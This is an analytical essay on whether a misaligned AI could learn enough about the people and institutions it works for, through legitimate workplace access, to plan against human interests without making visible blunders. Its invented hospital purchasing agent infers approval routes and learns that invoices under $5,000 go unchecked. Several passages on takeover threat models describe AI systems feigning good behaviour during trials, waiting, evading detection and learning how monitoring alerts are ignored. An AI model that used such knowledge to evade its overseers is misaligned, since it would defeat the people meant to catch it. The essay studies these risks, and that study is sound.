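# Could AI systems learn what they need to know about people and institutions from the access their work gives them?

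## What an AI would need to know, and how ordinary work could teach it

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a review for policymakers of the evidence on AI risks, defines misalignment slightly more broadly, as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. How much harm a misaligned AI could do depends on its abilities, the tools it can use, and what it knows about the people and organizations whose cooperation or inattention it would need.

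A misaligned AI that tried to move money without permission, or to keep its operators from switching it off, would have to deal with particular offices, each with its own rules and staff. If it didn't know them, it would make mistakes that people could see. This is one reason for optimism about AI risk, since clumsy early attempts would warn everyone else. But companies now give AI systems access to mailboxes, contracts and internal databases so that the systems can do useful work, and that material describes these same offices. An AI planning against human interests might therefore have already learned enough from its job to avoid such mistakes.

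### General and local knowledge

The large language models behind current AI systems learn mainly from public text. This gives them general knowledge that holds roughly everywhere, such as how hospitals usually buy supplies, what a purchase order is, how auditors look for fraud, and how people tend to respond to flattery or a deadline.

Local knowledge concerns one place or one person. Part of it is institutional knowledge, which is how a particular organization works in practice, including its rules, exceptions, systems and history, and who influences whom in it. The rest is human knowledge, which here means facts about particular people, such as their relationships, habits, skills and likely reactions. Local knowledge goes out of date, and most of it is not public. A knowledge gap is a fact about particular institutions or people that an AI does not know but would need for a plan to work.

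*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that receives an invoice that does not quite match the purchase order. Any model can compare the two documents, but the right next step depends on the company. One procedure lets staff accept a price difference below 250 euros from a preferred supplier, while a separate policy sends any difference on medical equipment to compliance review. An internal help article explains that in one subsidiary the responsible specialist depends on the plant, not the product category. Staff may also have settled the same mismatch the same way a dozen times without writing down a rule. No single document contains the whole answer, and the answer can change if, for example, the company cuts the limit from 250 euros to 100.

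The same researchers, who work at the business software company SAP, measured what a model does without such knowledge. They invented a company and wrote nine documents for it. Five covered purchasing and contained 11 rules, and the other four covered subjects such as personnel and served as distractors. An AI purchasing assistant then had to create or refuse a purchase request in ten scenarios, each run four times. Without the documents, it followed company policy in 30% of runs with each of the two 2025 models tested, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it often created requests that broke a rule. When software searched the documents and gave the assistant the five closest-matching passages, it followed policy in 70% and 80% of runs, respectively. When software first split the documents into single rules, each tagged with the circumstances in which it applied, the rates were 88% and 95%.

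Forty runs per setup is a small sample, the company is fictional, and the researchers call the result preliminary. The 30% figure is still instructive, because a stronger model would not know rules made up for the test and could only guess better or ask. The gap closed when the model was given the documents.

### How an AI system reads an organization

In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its instructions and makes a request, such as a search of a mailbox. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and makes the next request, and so on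 until it finishes the task.

Some definitions of "agent" are narrower. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word for systems that work with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does the same, and also includes delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent can do. Oversight of actions matters less for this question, since an agent that needs approval for every step can still read a great deal.

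An agent reaches an organization's data through connectors, which are links that let an AI system read or change data in another program, such as a mailbox or a customer database. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude inherits the permissions of the person who connects the service, so it cannot open a file that this person cannot open in the original program. Some connectors instead use a shared credential, a login that belongs to no single person, and can reach whatever that login can. An AI system's deployment access is the data and tools it may legitimately use because of its work.

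Connectors can grant read access, which lets the AI see a system, or write access, which lets it change one. Anthropic's course material ranks read access as the lower risk. That makes sense if the worry is damaged records, but an AI learns by reading, so a ban on changing anything doesn't stop it from learning. Genesis Automation Healthcare's press release *Following Its AHRMM26 Debut, Genesis Opens Agentic AI Design Partner Program* (2026) quotes the hospital software company's president describing an agent that recommends, simulates and alerts, but takes no action unless a healthcare professional chooses to follow its advice. The prototype still drew on records of 1.64 million procedures.

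A model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so reading does not by itself change the model. New material goes into the context window, which holds the limited number of tokens (word pieces) that the model can take into account at one time. The Anthropic guide reports that models recall material less accurately as the number of tokens grows, partly because a model has to relate pairs of tokens, and doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

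Agents therefore rely on retrieval, searching a store of documents and loading only the relevant pages. An agent can keep file names and links and open each item when needed. It can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back days later. When the window is nearly full, the model can summarize its work and start again from the summary, though the guide warns that a summary that cuts too much can lose details that turn out to matter later.

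### A month in a hospital's purchasing office

Hospitals already use AI for parts of their buying. Clarium (2026), a supply-chain software company, announced that Community Health Network, a group of nine hospitals based in Indianapolis, was deploying its platform to cut surgical spending. The work starts with preference cards, which list the exact products and quantities each surgeon requires for a procedure, and the network's chief executive named contracting and procurement as later areas. The example below uses an invented agent that does more than these products. For a month it handles purchasing at one hospital. It takes requests from the wards, compares suppliers, drafts orders, follows up on approvals and matches invoices. It works through a purchasing officer's account, which gives it access to her mailbox, the shared contract folder and the ordering system.

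In the first week, the agent reads the supply contracts because it needs them to place orders, and learns the prices, renewal dates and penalty clauses. It learns from the purchasing rules that the finance director must sign any order above $20,000. Over the next two weeks, it gets information from the mailbox that the contracts and rules lack. Metadata (data about a message other than its content) show who wrote to whom, when, and how quickly the reply came. Requests to the finance director wait for days, but those also sent to his deputy come back signed within the hour. The agent starts copying in the deputy, as a sensible clerk would.

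One supplier of infusion tubing is the cheapest in every comparison, yet the hospital never orders from it. The agent finds no complaints or failed deliveries to explain this. The head of purchasing stopped trusting the firm after a conversation at a trade fair, and she has never put the reason in writing. The agent also finds mentions of a dispute with a distributor, but the papers are in a legal department folder that the purchasing officer cannot open, so the agent cannot either. A second copy of the same model, doing the same job at a hospital in another city, has found that this distributor stops inspecting returned goods in the last week of each quarter. That discovery has not reached the first copy, even though the two have identical weights.

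### Five conditions for closing a gap

The month suggests what has to go right before access closes a knowledge gap:

1. The AI can reach the record.
2. The record contains the fact.
3. The AI infers the fact correctly.
4. The AI retains the fact, or shares it with the copies that need it.
5. All of this happens before the fact matters.

The agent cannot reach the legal department's folder because somebody at the hospital chose a setting that blocks it. With a shared credential and broad rights, the agent might have been able to open it. Being able to open a folder also does not mean the agent has read it. Anthropic describes its mail, calendar and file connectors as retrieving the minimum information that a request needs. In the SAP experiment, the assistant with document search approved a request for notebooks that lacked a cost center, the budget code the company required on every purchase.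 The rule was in a searchable finance policy, but its wording did not resemble a request for notebooks, and the search never returned it.

In the case of the distrusted supplier, a record exists but leaves out the fact. The missing fact is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and in some cases could not put into words. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a preprint on AI systems for companies, makes the strong claim that most of what makes organizations effective is tacit. It finds this knowledge in chat threads, voice notes, recorded calls and the margins of proposals, and in the difference between what a customer database records and what happened. A connector might one day give an AI access to a recorded call, but the trade-fair conversation left no record to connect to.

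In the deputy example, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion. Fast replies may mean that the deputy has real authority, or only that he sits near the finance director and carries papers in to him. Copying him in works either way, so the agent could not learn which is true from a month of successful orders. But a plan that relied on the deputy's own authority would work only if he had it. Kirchdorfer and colleagues found a simpler case of this problem. Their best setup still made mistakes, mainly because the software had given one rule too wide a scope, which led the assistant to refuse requests that the company allowed.

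What the agent learns about the deputy lasts only as long as the notes or the mailbox. It could also be pooled, meaning combined with what other copies or customers' deployments have learned so that all copies have it. Whether this can happen may depend on the hospital's contract with its vendor. Mondaq's *Before You Sign The AI Contract*, a checklist for healthcare executives, advises buyers to ask whether the vendor may train its models on their data or combine it with data from other customers, and warns that the answers may be spread across several documents. Under a permissive contract, the discovery about returned goods could reach the first hospital's copy through the next round of training.

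Facts can go out of date or arrive too late to be useful. If the finance director retires or the signature limit changes, an agent that relies on old notes would be confidently wrong. A month's work does not include an annual audit, so the agent learns how the auditors behave only if last year's messages are still in the mailbox. Timing also matters for AI systems in general, because they could gain wide access either before or after they gain the planning ability to misuse it.

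All five conditions must hold for the AI to learn a fact. If each held for 80% of facts, independently of the others, access would supply about a third of the missing facts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a plan that needed three such facts would have all of them less than 4% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and the AI's real prospects are better for at least two reasons. The same fact often leaves traces in several records, and a planner can choose a plan that suits the facts it has. If the agent knows that it does not know why the hospital avoids the tubing supplier, it can ask, or leave that supplier alone. It makes a visible mistake if it assumes the missing orders are an oversight, buys from the firm, and has to explain the purchase to the head of purchasing.

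### Which facts matter

Most of what the agent learns in its month, such as glove sizes, delivery windows and the product codes on thousands of preference cards, would be no use in a plan against anyone. A fact is strategically relevant if it bears on whether a plan would succeed or whether people would catch it in time. At the hospital, that means who can stop an order, who would notice a false one, and which checks staff really carry out. The rules require a clerk to compare every invoice with the order and the delivery note. The invoice log shows that clerks do this above $5,000 and approve the rest unread, which is more useful to a dishonest planner than all the contracts together.

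Security specialists call this kind of information gathering reconnaissance, which Bengio and colleagues define as the process by which attackers learn about a target, typically its weaknesses, entry points and valuable assets. An AI purchasing agent gathers some of this information in its ordinary work, because it has to learn who approves orders and what holds them up. It has no comparable reason to learn who would become suspicious, or who would phone whom if an order looked odd, and those facts rarely come up while everything is going well.

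Whether a fact is relevant also depends on the plan. Hardly any scheme against human interests at large would run through one hospital's purchasing office, and even perfect knowledge of its invoice checks would be of little use elsewhere. The same kind of office work at a company that trains AI models would expose an agent to different facts, such as who reviews the alerts when an AI system misbehaves and how many of those alerts nobody opens.

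## The case that ordinary work would close the gap

The pessimistic reply, generalizing from the purchasing agent's month, is that AI systems would learn through legitimate work the facts about institutions and people that a plan against human interests would need. No single work sets out the whole argument. Its parts are scattered across writing from 2019 to 2023 on how AI systems might take power from people, and none of that writing argues from the contents of company records. The version below combines the parts and adds that step.

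### The argument, step by step

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives three reasons to expect people to build AI systems that plan and understand their position in the world. He puts the most weight on usefulness. Selling products or pursuing political goals involves dealing with stakeholders and allocating resources, which an AI would do badly if it didn't understand what was going on. In an office, this means the employer has to show the AI how things work there, as the SAP experiment with the fictional company suggests. Carlsmith cautions that claims of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. Self-driving cars get by with little big-picture understanding, and a translation agent doesn't need an organization chart. The premise that useful AI needs this understanding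 holds best for work that involves many people.

Most of the context such work requires is information about decisions. An agent that routes an order has to know who may approve it, who stands in when that person is away, and which exceptions earlier approvers allowed. The employer can't withhold the sensitive facts, because they are often the ones the agent needs. Withholding a document may not help much either. Carlsmith points out that an AI could infer something strategically important from a source that seemed harmless to the people who provided it, much as the hospital agent inferred the deputy's influence from reply times.

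Models also read far faster than staff. Suppose a purchasing officer's mailbox holds five years of messages, 50 each working day, at 150 words each. A new colleague reading at 250 words a minute would need about 16 working weeks, so new colleagues don't read it all. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) describes an imagined AI that reads thousands of pages in a few minutes. At that pace, the mailbox would take an hour or less. The agent would still need notes or summaries to keep what it read, and a reason to open the old messages.

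An agent in one office sees only that office, but a developer can run a successful model in many places at once. In Cotra's scenario the developer deploys hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies, and Carlsmith thinks copies may share information much more effectively than human groups do. Copies could matter even if they share nothing, since a plan may need only one of them in the right office. If one deployment in 10,000 is at an organization whose inner workings matter to some plan, 100,000 deployments would include about ten at such organizations. The copies have the same weights, so a goal that training accidentally produced in one would probably be present in the others. Christiano (2023), an alignment researcher, treats such correlated faults as a central part of the danger in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, because other AI systems could catch a single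 system that misbehaved.

Finally, the AI would not have to steal anything. Security staff look for people who open files their jobs don't require, but the agent's job would require opening these files, as it would for any employee in the same role. The AI could even learn without any harmful intent for someone to detect. It could learn a hospital's approval routes in order to handle orders, then form a harmful plan a year later, when it met a situation that its developers had never tested.

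Of these steps, the argument depends most on the content of the material that employers share. A slower reader would take months instead of hours, and fewer copies would see fewer offices. An AI that had to break into files could still learn, though at a higher risk of detection. But if the shared material did not show how decisions are made and who makes them, even a million fast readers would learn only details such as glove sizes and delivery windows. Employers have good reason to share this information for routine decisions, since an agent can't route orders without knowing where they go. They have less reason to share it for unusual ones. An employer has no commercial reason to tell a purchasing agent how the hospital investigates fraud, although old mail may describe an investigation.

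### Why buyers and sellers would widen access

Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to correct each purchase request on which an assistant broke company policy. For every hundred requests, the clerk would spend 700 minutes on corrections at the 30% compliance that the SAP assistant managed without documents, but 120 minutes at the 88% that the weaker model reached with tagged rules. The ten-minute figure is invented, but it shows why buyers have an incentive to improve compliance. Sellers have the same incentive, because few customers would keep paying for an assistant that needed so much correction.

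Convenience also favors broad access. Carlsmith observes that one personal assistant is easier to work with than separate assistants for email, scheduling, travel and research. The single assistant can also see all four, so it can connect a trip in the calendar with a dispute in an email.

An employer that gives an AI system more access keeps most of the benefit, while the harm from an AI's plan against human interests at large would fall mostly on other people. Carlsmith makes this argument about deploying a risky AI system, which he compares to emitting carbon, and it also applies to giving a system more data. He also notes that drug companies compete hard without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. Similar forces restrain access. A hospital is itself penalized for leaking patient files, and it gains almost nothing by letting an AI purchasing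 agent read personnel records. So the commercial pressure to widen access is strong for data that a job uses and weak for other data.

AI developers feel the pressure too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in safety work. She said that checking everything those systems do will slow developers down, but that not doing so may give AI systems the power to take over. An AI that helps run the checks has to know how they work, and that knowledge would be especially useful to a misaligned AI that wants to avoid being caught.

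### What Carlsmith, Christiano and Cotra claim about knowledge

Carlsmith only implies that AI systems would learn enough about people and institutions. His report concerns systems with strategic awareness, meaning models of the world that let them answer questions such as what would happen if they tried to stop people from turning them off "about as well as humans can." General knowledge meets much of this modest standard, since a person can answer sensibly without knowing which engineer holds the password. He mentions knowledge gained after deployment mainly to explain why tests beforehand can't cover everything. He doesn't describe how an AI would come to know a particular institution, and he warns that AI systems that seek power would find it hard to gain, partly because governments, companies and laboratories would be watching. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe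 from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

The knowledge claim is also only implicit in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on AI systems that come to seek influence. These systems first gain influence by being useful and looking innocuous, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Christiano argues that any attempt to suppress them depends on an "epistemic advantage," meaning that whoever suppresses them must know or understand something they don't. A knowledge gap is one such advantage, and access to records would erode it. But Christiano attributes the loss of epistemic advantage to AI systems that can outthink their overseers. The essay comes closer to knowledge about people in an example where someone builds a predictive model of a voter called Bob and searches for actions that will win his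 vote, though Christiano does not discuss what data about Bob the model would need.

Christiano's 2023 talk comes closest to stating the claim for institutions in general. He imagines a world in which AI systems run warehouses, data centers and investment firms, handle complicated lawsuits and write most code, all before anything goes badly wrong. These systems have seen far more data about their own domain than any person has, so people are the ones who lack institutional knowledge. Christiano says he could not explain how an Amazon warehouse works today but trusts that somebody can, which would no longer be true in the future he describes. This is a strong reason to expect AI systems to understand the institutions they run. It helps less with the present question, because optimists are counting on failures that come early, while people still run the institutions AI systems work in.

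Cotra explicitly claims that an AI would gain this kind of knowledge, though her claim is about the AI's own developer. In her essay, an invented company trains a model on many kinds of task, with people rating the results, and the model comes to understand how the company trains it and the psychology of its raters. She compares the model to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner, which is a good example of what this report means by institutional knowledge. The company doesn't want to prevent the model from learning this, because a model that understands its situation makes a better assistant. She argues that hiding every clue about that situation would sharply reduce the model's economic value.

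Her reasoning only partly applies to a customer's office. The commercial motive is the same, but her model learns about its raters mostly in training, before it has any outside job, and she thinks censorship would fail because the training material contains the same clues in many forms. Facts about one hospital aren't repeated that way, and only one person knows the reason for avoiding the tubing supplier. Cotra also assumes an AI that can do frontier research by itself, and she calls the scenario simplified. She thinks it more likely that the leading systems would already have years of training from the work of deployed predecessors. Workplace experience would then enter the weights, and her argument would be much closer to the one about access.

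### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the argument is that access would give an AI full understanding of an organization, including its unwritten habits and how its staff would react to something new. An AI with that understanding could expect its plans to work. The weak version is that access would close enough gaps for the AI to avoid blunders that people would recognize as such, though much would remain hidden from it.

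The weak version may be enough, because the optimistic case depends on failures that people can see. An AI that can't carry out any of its plans can still avoid visible failures if it can tell which attempts would fail and doesn't make them. Suppose the hospital agent wanted to divert $200,000. It knows that the finance director signs anything above $20,000, but not whether his deputy could sign instead. It knows too little to steal the money but enough to see that trying would be foolish, so the hospital would go on seeing a reliable purchasing agent.

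Carlsmith argues that as AI systems get better at predicting what people will detect, they should make fewer visible attempts at misbehavior, and people may wrongly conclude that the earlier problems have been solved. He allows that detection methods may improve too. Cotra adds that a developer who catches a failed attempt and penalizes the model for it may only teach it to be more patient. Christiano says in his talk that a model corrected for half-measures may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehavior that people would discover. He says it is unclear which would happen, so good behavior after a correction is weak evidence either way.

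The weak version removes a warning but does not by itself lead to harm, because a misaligned AI would still have to gain more knowledge or power before it could do much. It may, however, be able to wait. In Christiano's 2019 essay, influence-seeking systems cooperate until people could no longer recover if the systems failed together. He also fears that if people deal well with every small failure, they may never get a medium-sized one that would move them to act.

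Running many copies helps the AI find a useful office, but it also makes detection more likely. If 1,000 copies each independently tried something with a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that nobody caught any of them would be about 1 in 23,000. To avoid detection, almost all copies would have to hold back, including those in offices they barely understood. Christiano himself thinks AI systems will very likely do some strange things in public, and that researchers have a good chance of demonstrating the problem in the laboratory if it is real.

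But a visible mistake helps only if people respond to it. In the 2023 talk, Christiano guessed that a chatbot threatening to murder a user's family would not persuade people to give up the technology. If he is right, a misaligned AI could survive some blunders, as long as they weren't serious enough to make people change course.

The weak version is most open to objection when an AI doesn't know it is missing a fact, as might happen to the purchasing agent with the tubing supplier.

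## The case that important gaps would remain

The pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) that overconfident AI systems could be a reason for optimism. The title refers to a video of an online game in which one player charges at the enemy while his team is still planning, and gets the whole team killed. Similarly, most AI systems with harmful goals might wait until they were ready, but the most overconfident could spoil the others' plans by acting first, failing in public and putting people on guard.

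### Why the worst planner would act first

The argument is that high ability does not rule out foolishness, so among many AI systems, some would probably misjudge their chances badly. titotal mentions Brian Josephson, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who believed in psychokinesis, and an early version of ChatGPT that summarized quantum mechanics well but talked nonsense about a falling elephant.

A system planning to take power would have to predict how people would respond in order to choose when to act. titotal argues that the system could not learn many of the relevant facts without large experiments, which might expose it. Waiting is also risky, because its developers might replace it, a rival AI might act first, or the public might demand a ban.

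titotal turned this into a simple simulation. It has 1,000 AI systems, all secretly planning to take over, and each needs 10 years of preparation for a good chance of success. None of them knows this figure, so each one guesses. The guesses average 10 years with a standard deviation of 2, which puts about two-thirds of them between 8 and 12. Each system attacks when its own guess runs out, so the lowest guess sets the date of the first attack. That date was most often about 3.8 years, when the attacker had less than half the preparation it needed.

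Access to records could make the guesses more accurate, but they would have to improve a lot. The earliest of 1,000 guesses usually falls about 3.1 standard deviations before the average, so access would have to cut the standard deviation from two years to about four months to bring the first attack within a year of the right time.

With 10 systems instead of 1,000, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years. It comes on time only if every system overestimates the preparation it needs. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000 with ten systems and 1 in 8 with three. titotal also simulated models released one after another over five years, with later models needing less preparation and estimating it more accurately. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

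The AI side won in one version, which ran for 50 years. The preparation needed fell from 100 years for the earliest systems to one year for the latest, and the early guesses were off by only about 10 years, so the overconfident early systems were still preparing when capable ones arrived. When titotal cut the earliest systems' preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

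titotal calls all of this speculation about technology that doesn't exist yet, and says the simulations are not serious predictions. The essay also concedes that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to overwhelming very quickly, which titotal thinks extremely unlikely. Some writers hold that a sufficiently capable AI would not blunder at all, in which case any warning would have to come from weaker systems.

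The simulation also assumes that the systems make their errors independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they would probably share many misjudgments, though each would read different files. If 90% of the variance in the guesses came from an error common to all 1,000 systems, and the rest from what each had seen locally, the first attack would typically come at about year eight. It would be on time or late in about one run in seven. titotal's conclusion would still hold in most runs, but the warning would come much later and from a better-prepared attacker.

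An AI could also allow for its own uncertainty by waiting until it was almost certain to win. titotal doubts that every AI would be so cautious, since one that valued success highly enough might try even with a one-in-a-million chance. Whether people would respond is also unclear. Christiano doubted that a chatbot's murder threats would make people give up the technology. titotal expects a strong reaction to killings, noting that the September 11 attacks, which killed about 3,000 people, changed air travel for two decades.

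### Knowledge of time and place

titotal assumes that the systems' guesses would stay inaccurate. An older argument about central planning helps explain why they might. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central authority could not run an economy well because no single mind has the necessary knowledge. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place." One person knows of a machine that stands idle, and another knows which ship is about to sail half empty.

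Hayek gave two reasons why this knowledge does not reach central planners. Statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may determine the right decision. Circumstances also keep changing, so a plan based on last month's report may already be wrong. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot."

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) applies a similar argument to the history of governments. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, saw the book as the final stage of the long struggle by economists in Hayek's tradition against central planning. Scott writes that states make local life "legible," meaning that they simplify it until officials can record and manage it. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, he explains that local names for people and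 places suit those who already know the area, while official names have to work for a stranger in many areas at once.

Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, retells Scott's example of 18th-century Prussia, where foresters cleared mixed woods and planted rows of Norway spruce because it yielded the most lumber. States that looked only at timber overlooked the food, medicine and other goods that forests supply, according to Cato Unbound's summary of the argument. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical know-how that records leave out. He writes that "there is no substitute for mētis" when people must judge quickly and interpret early signs that things are going well or badly. A misaligned AI would need this kind of judgment to notice that a colleague was becoming suspicious.

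But Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, a reply to Scott's essay, notes that Scott's planners reshaped society to make it easier to know, and often learned much of what they needed to administer it. An employer does something similar when it splits its policies into tagged rules for an AI to use, as in the SAP experiment. The messages in a mailbox are also less simplified than a census or a map of timber yields, because colleagues wrote them for one another.

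### A copy in every office

Hayek's central planner had to rely on reports from elsewhere. An AI could instead have a copy in each office that reads the original messages the day people send them. Much of his argument would then lose its force, because each copy would see the details that statistics leave out and could keep up with changes that people write about.

The hospital's head of purchasing is still Hayek's "man on the spot." She knows why she avoids the tubing supplier, while the copy has only what reached the records. Hayek adds that other people can use such knowledge only if they leave the decision to the person who has it or get that person's active cooperation. A misaligned AI could not openly ask for help with its plan, though it could ask innocent-sounding questions in the course of its work.

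Copies would also have to combine what they know. Hayek acknowledged that the "man on the spot" needs some information from elsewhere, and argued that prices supply it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users use less of it without knowing why. But a copy in one hospital could not learn from prices what a copy in another had found out about a distributor. Because the copies have identical weights, each could predict how the other would reason, but not what the other had read. They would need messages, shared files or further training on both hospitals' data, and the people who run the messaging, file or training systems could monitor this sharing.

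How much this matters depends on the plan. A copy that could carry out a plan alone in a single office would need nothing from the others. A plan that required coordinated action in fifty institutions would run into most of the problem Hayek described. But he was explaining how a whole economy makes good use of scattered knowledge, which is harder than stealing from one hospital. He was also impressed by how little each person needs to know to act correctly when guided by prices. That helps the case for access, since the purchasing agent doesn't need to know why copying in the deputy gets orders signed quickly.

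### Whether trust comes before access

Another reason for optimism is that people decide how much power an AI gets. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that organizations will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more responsibility.

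One of their examples concerns the gap between records and practice. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that doctors haven't noticed. An AI that learned about an organization from its files could make the same kind of error by mistaking a record of people's decisions for the reasons behind them.

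Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to learn slowly from real work, because mistakes have serious consequences, much of what organizations know is tacit, and privacy concerns limit what they share with AI companies. AI systems may have to learn complex tasks separately in each organization. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice over more than two decades, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself without risk.

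Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing about the decisions companies will let AI make than about what they will let it read. A company that would never let a new assistant approve payments might let it search five years of mail on its first day, since a poor summary does little harm. They would answer this with least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the access its task requires, but the rule helps only if companies apply it.

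A trial period also does less to stop an AI that behaves well in order to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI has a reliability gap and spreads slowly, but rejects the view that it is merely a tool. The distinction matters because a mere tool would have no motive to behave well just to pass a trial. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, and criticize forecasts in which AI simply dissolves human institutions.

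Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't think an AI refutes this by talking people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. If they are right, an AI that knew a great deal about the finance director might still be no better than a skilled con artist at getting him to sign.

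### Facts that do not exist yet

Plans depend partly on things that have not happened yet. An AI cannot learn from any file how a hospital's staff will react to an event they have never faced. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that better information processing therefore helps less as plans get longer. They compare this to weather forecasting, where sophisticated models easily beat simple rules a few days ahead but lose their advantage further out. They expect an AI engineer to be more useful than an AI chief executive, and think that an AI making long-term plans would have no great advantage over people using AI tools for short tasks. Office staff, for example, could use such tools to search the same mailbox for signs of fraud that the AI could search.

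Their evidence includes Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored lower on average than doctors. This is weak support, because boards choose executives for several qualities, which lowers the average on any one of them. The comparison also covers only the human range of ability. The authors say that they state their claims more confidently than they hold them. As one reader commented under the essay, an AI would need to find only one strategy that works. It might choose a short plan in an office it understood well.

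Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI systems would learn much on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. (They equate this to 5 million years of work, but their own figures give 500,000.) They conclude that training would determine many of a system's fundamental abilities. That may be true of skills, but an agent may need only one sentence to learn a local fact, such as the rule that the finance director signs orders above $20,000.

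### Questions that evidence could answer

The case for access and the case for lasting gaps disagree about these questions:

1. How much of an organization's data can an ordinary agent read, and do employers wait for proof of reliability before they let it read more?
2. Do permissions and least privilege still hold after a company has used agents for a while, or do people loosen them for convenience?
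3. How many of the facts that decide whether a plan works ever reach a record? Studies of unwritten workplace knowledge can give a rough idea.
4. How accurately can an AI infer from records who has influence in an organization, or how a particular person will react?
5. How quickly do agents learn to apply what they read, and do they recognize when they are missing a fact?
6. Do separate deployments pool what they learn, and do copies of one model make the same mistakes?
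7. How often do human insiders, who have legitimate access and years of local experience, still fail because they misjudged a colleague or a check?
8. Will AI systems gain wide access before or after they can plan well enough to misuse it? If access comes first, capable planners could start with much of the local knowledge they need. If planning ability comes first, some systems might act while their knowledge is still poor.

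## How much workplace data AI systems can reach

In 2023, an AI system at work could usually read only what an employee pasted into it. By October 2026, a company could keep one continuously present in its team chat, with links to mail, code and customer records. It is harder to establish how much these systems read in practice, because the published figures count firms, accounts and the text that models write, but not the text they read.

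### From pasted text to connected records

The chatbots that office workers started using in 2023 generally weren't connected to their employers' systems. If the hospital's purchasing officer wanted help with a supply contract, she copied the text into the chat window. The chatbot could read that contract, but not the correspondence about it unless she pasted that in too. Her employer could forbid pasting or block the website, but it had no setting to control which files the chatbot could read.

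AI assistants built into office suites can select the material they use to answer a question, instead of relying on the user to supply it. Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to large companies in November 2023, and Google put its Gemini models into Workspace, its package of mail, documents and calendars. When the purchasing officer asks such an assistant about a supplier, it searches the mail and files she can already open, and may find a message she forgot or never read. The employer decides to buy the licence, but the officer's existing permissions determine what the assistant can reach, including any file a colleague once shared too widely.

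Connectors extended this reach to other companies' programs. OpenAI calls its connectors "apps" and packages them with reusable instructions as "plugins". OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) describes a sales plugin that combines a team's playbook with its customer database, so an agent can prepare a reply from current records and past proposals.

Connecting an AI system to workplace data can require consent at several levels. According to OpenAI's *App security whitepaper*, only a workspace's owners or administrators can add a custom app. Further settings determine when ChatGPT may read a connected account or act in it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says these settings cannot override the workspace's policies or change what the account can open in the original program.

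In February 2026, OpenAI announced Frontier, a platform that links agents to a company's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing systems and internal tools. CIOL's *OpenAI Frontier Puts AI Agents Closer To Everyday Enterprise Work* described companies' existing agents as working with limited context and narrow permissions. Connecting them more widely took labor. TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* reported that OpenAI did not yet sell Frontier as a packaged product and planned to place its own engineers inside customers such as HP, State Farm and Uber to connect it to their existing systems. Data in old or unusual software may therefore stay out of an AI's reach even if the organization never decided to restrict it.

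### Agents that belong to a team

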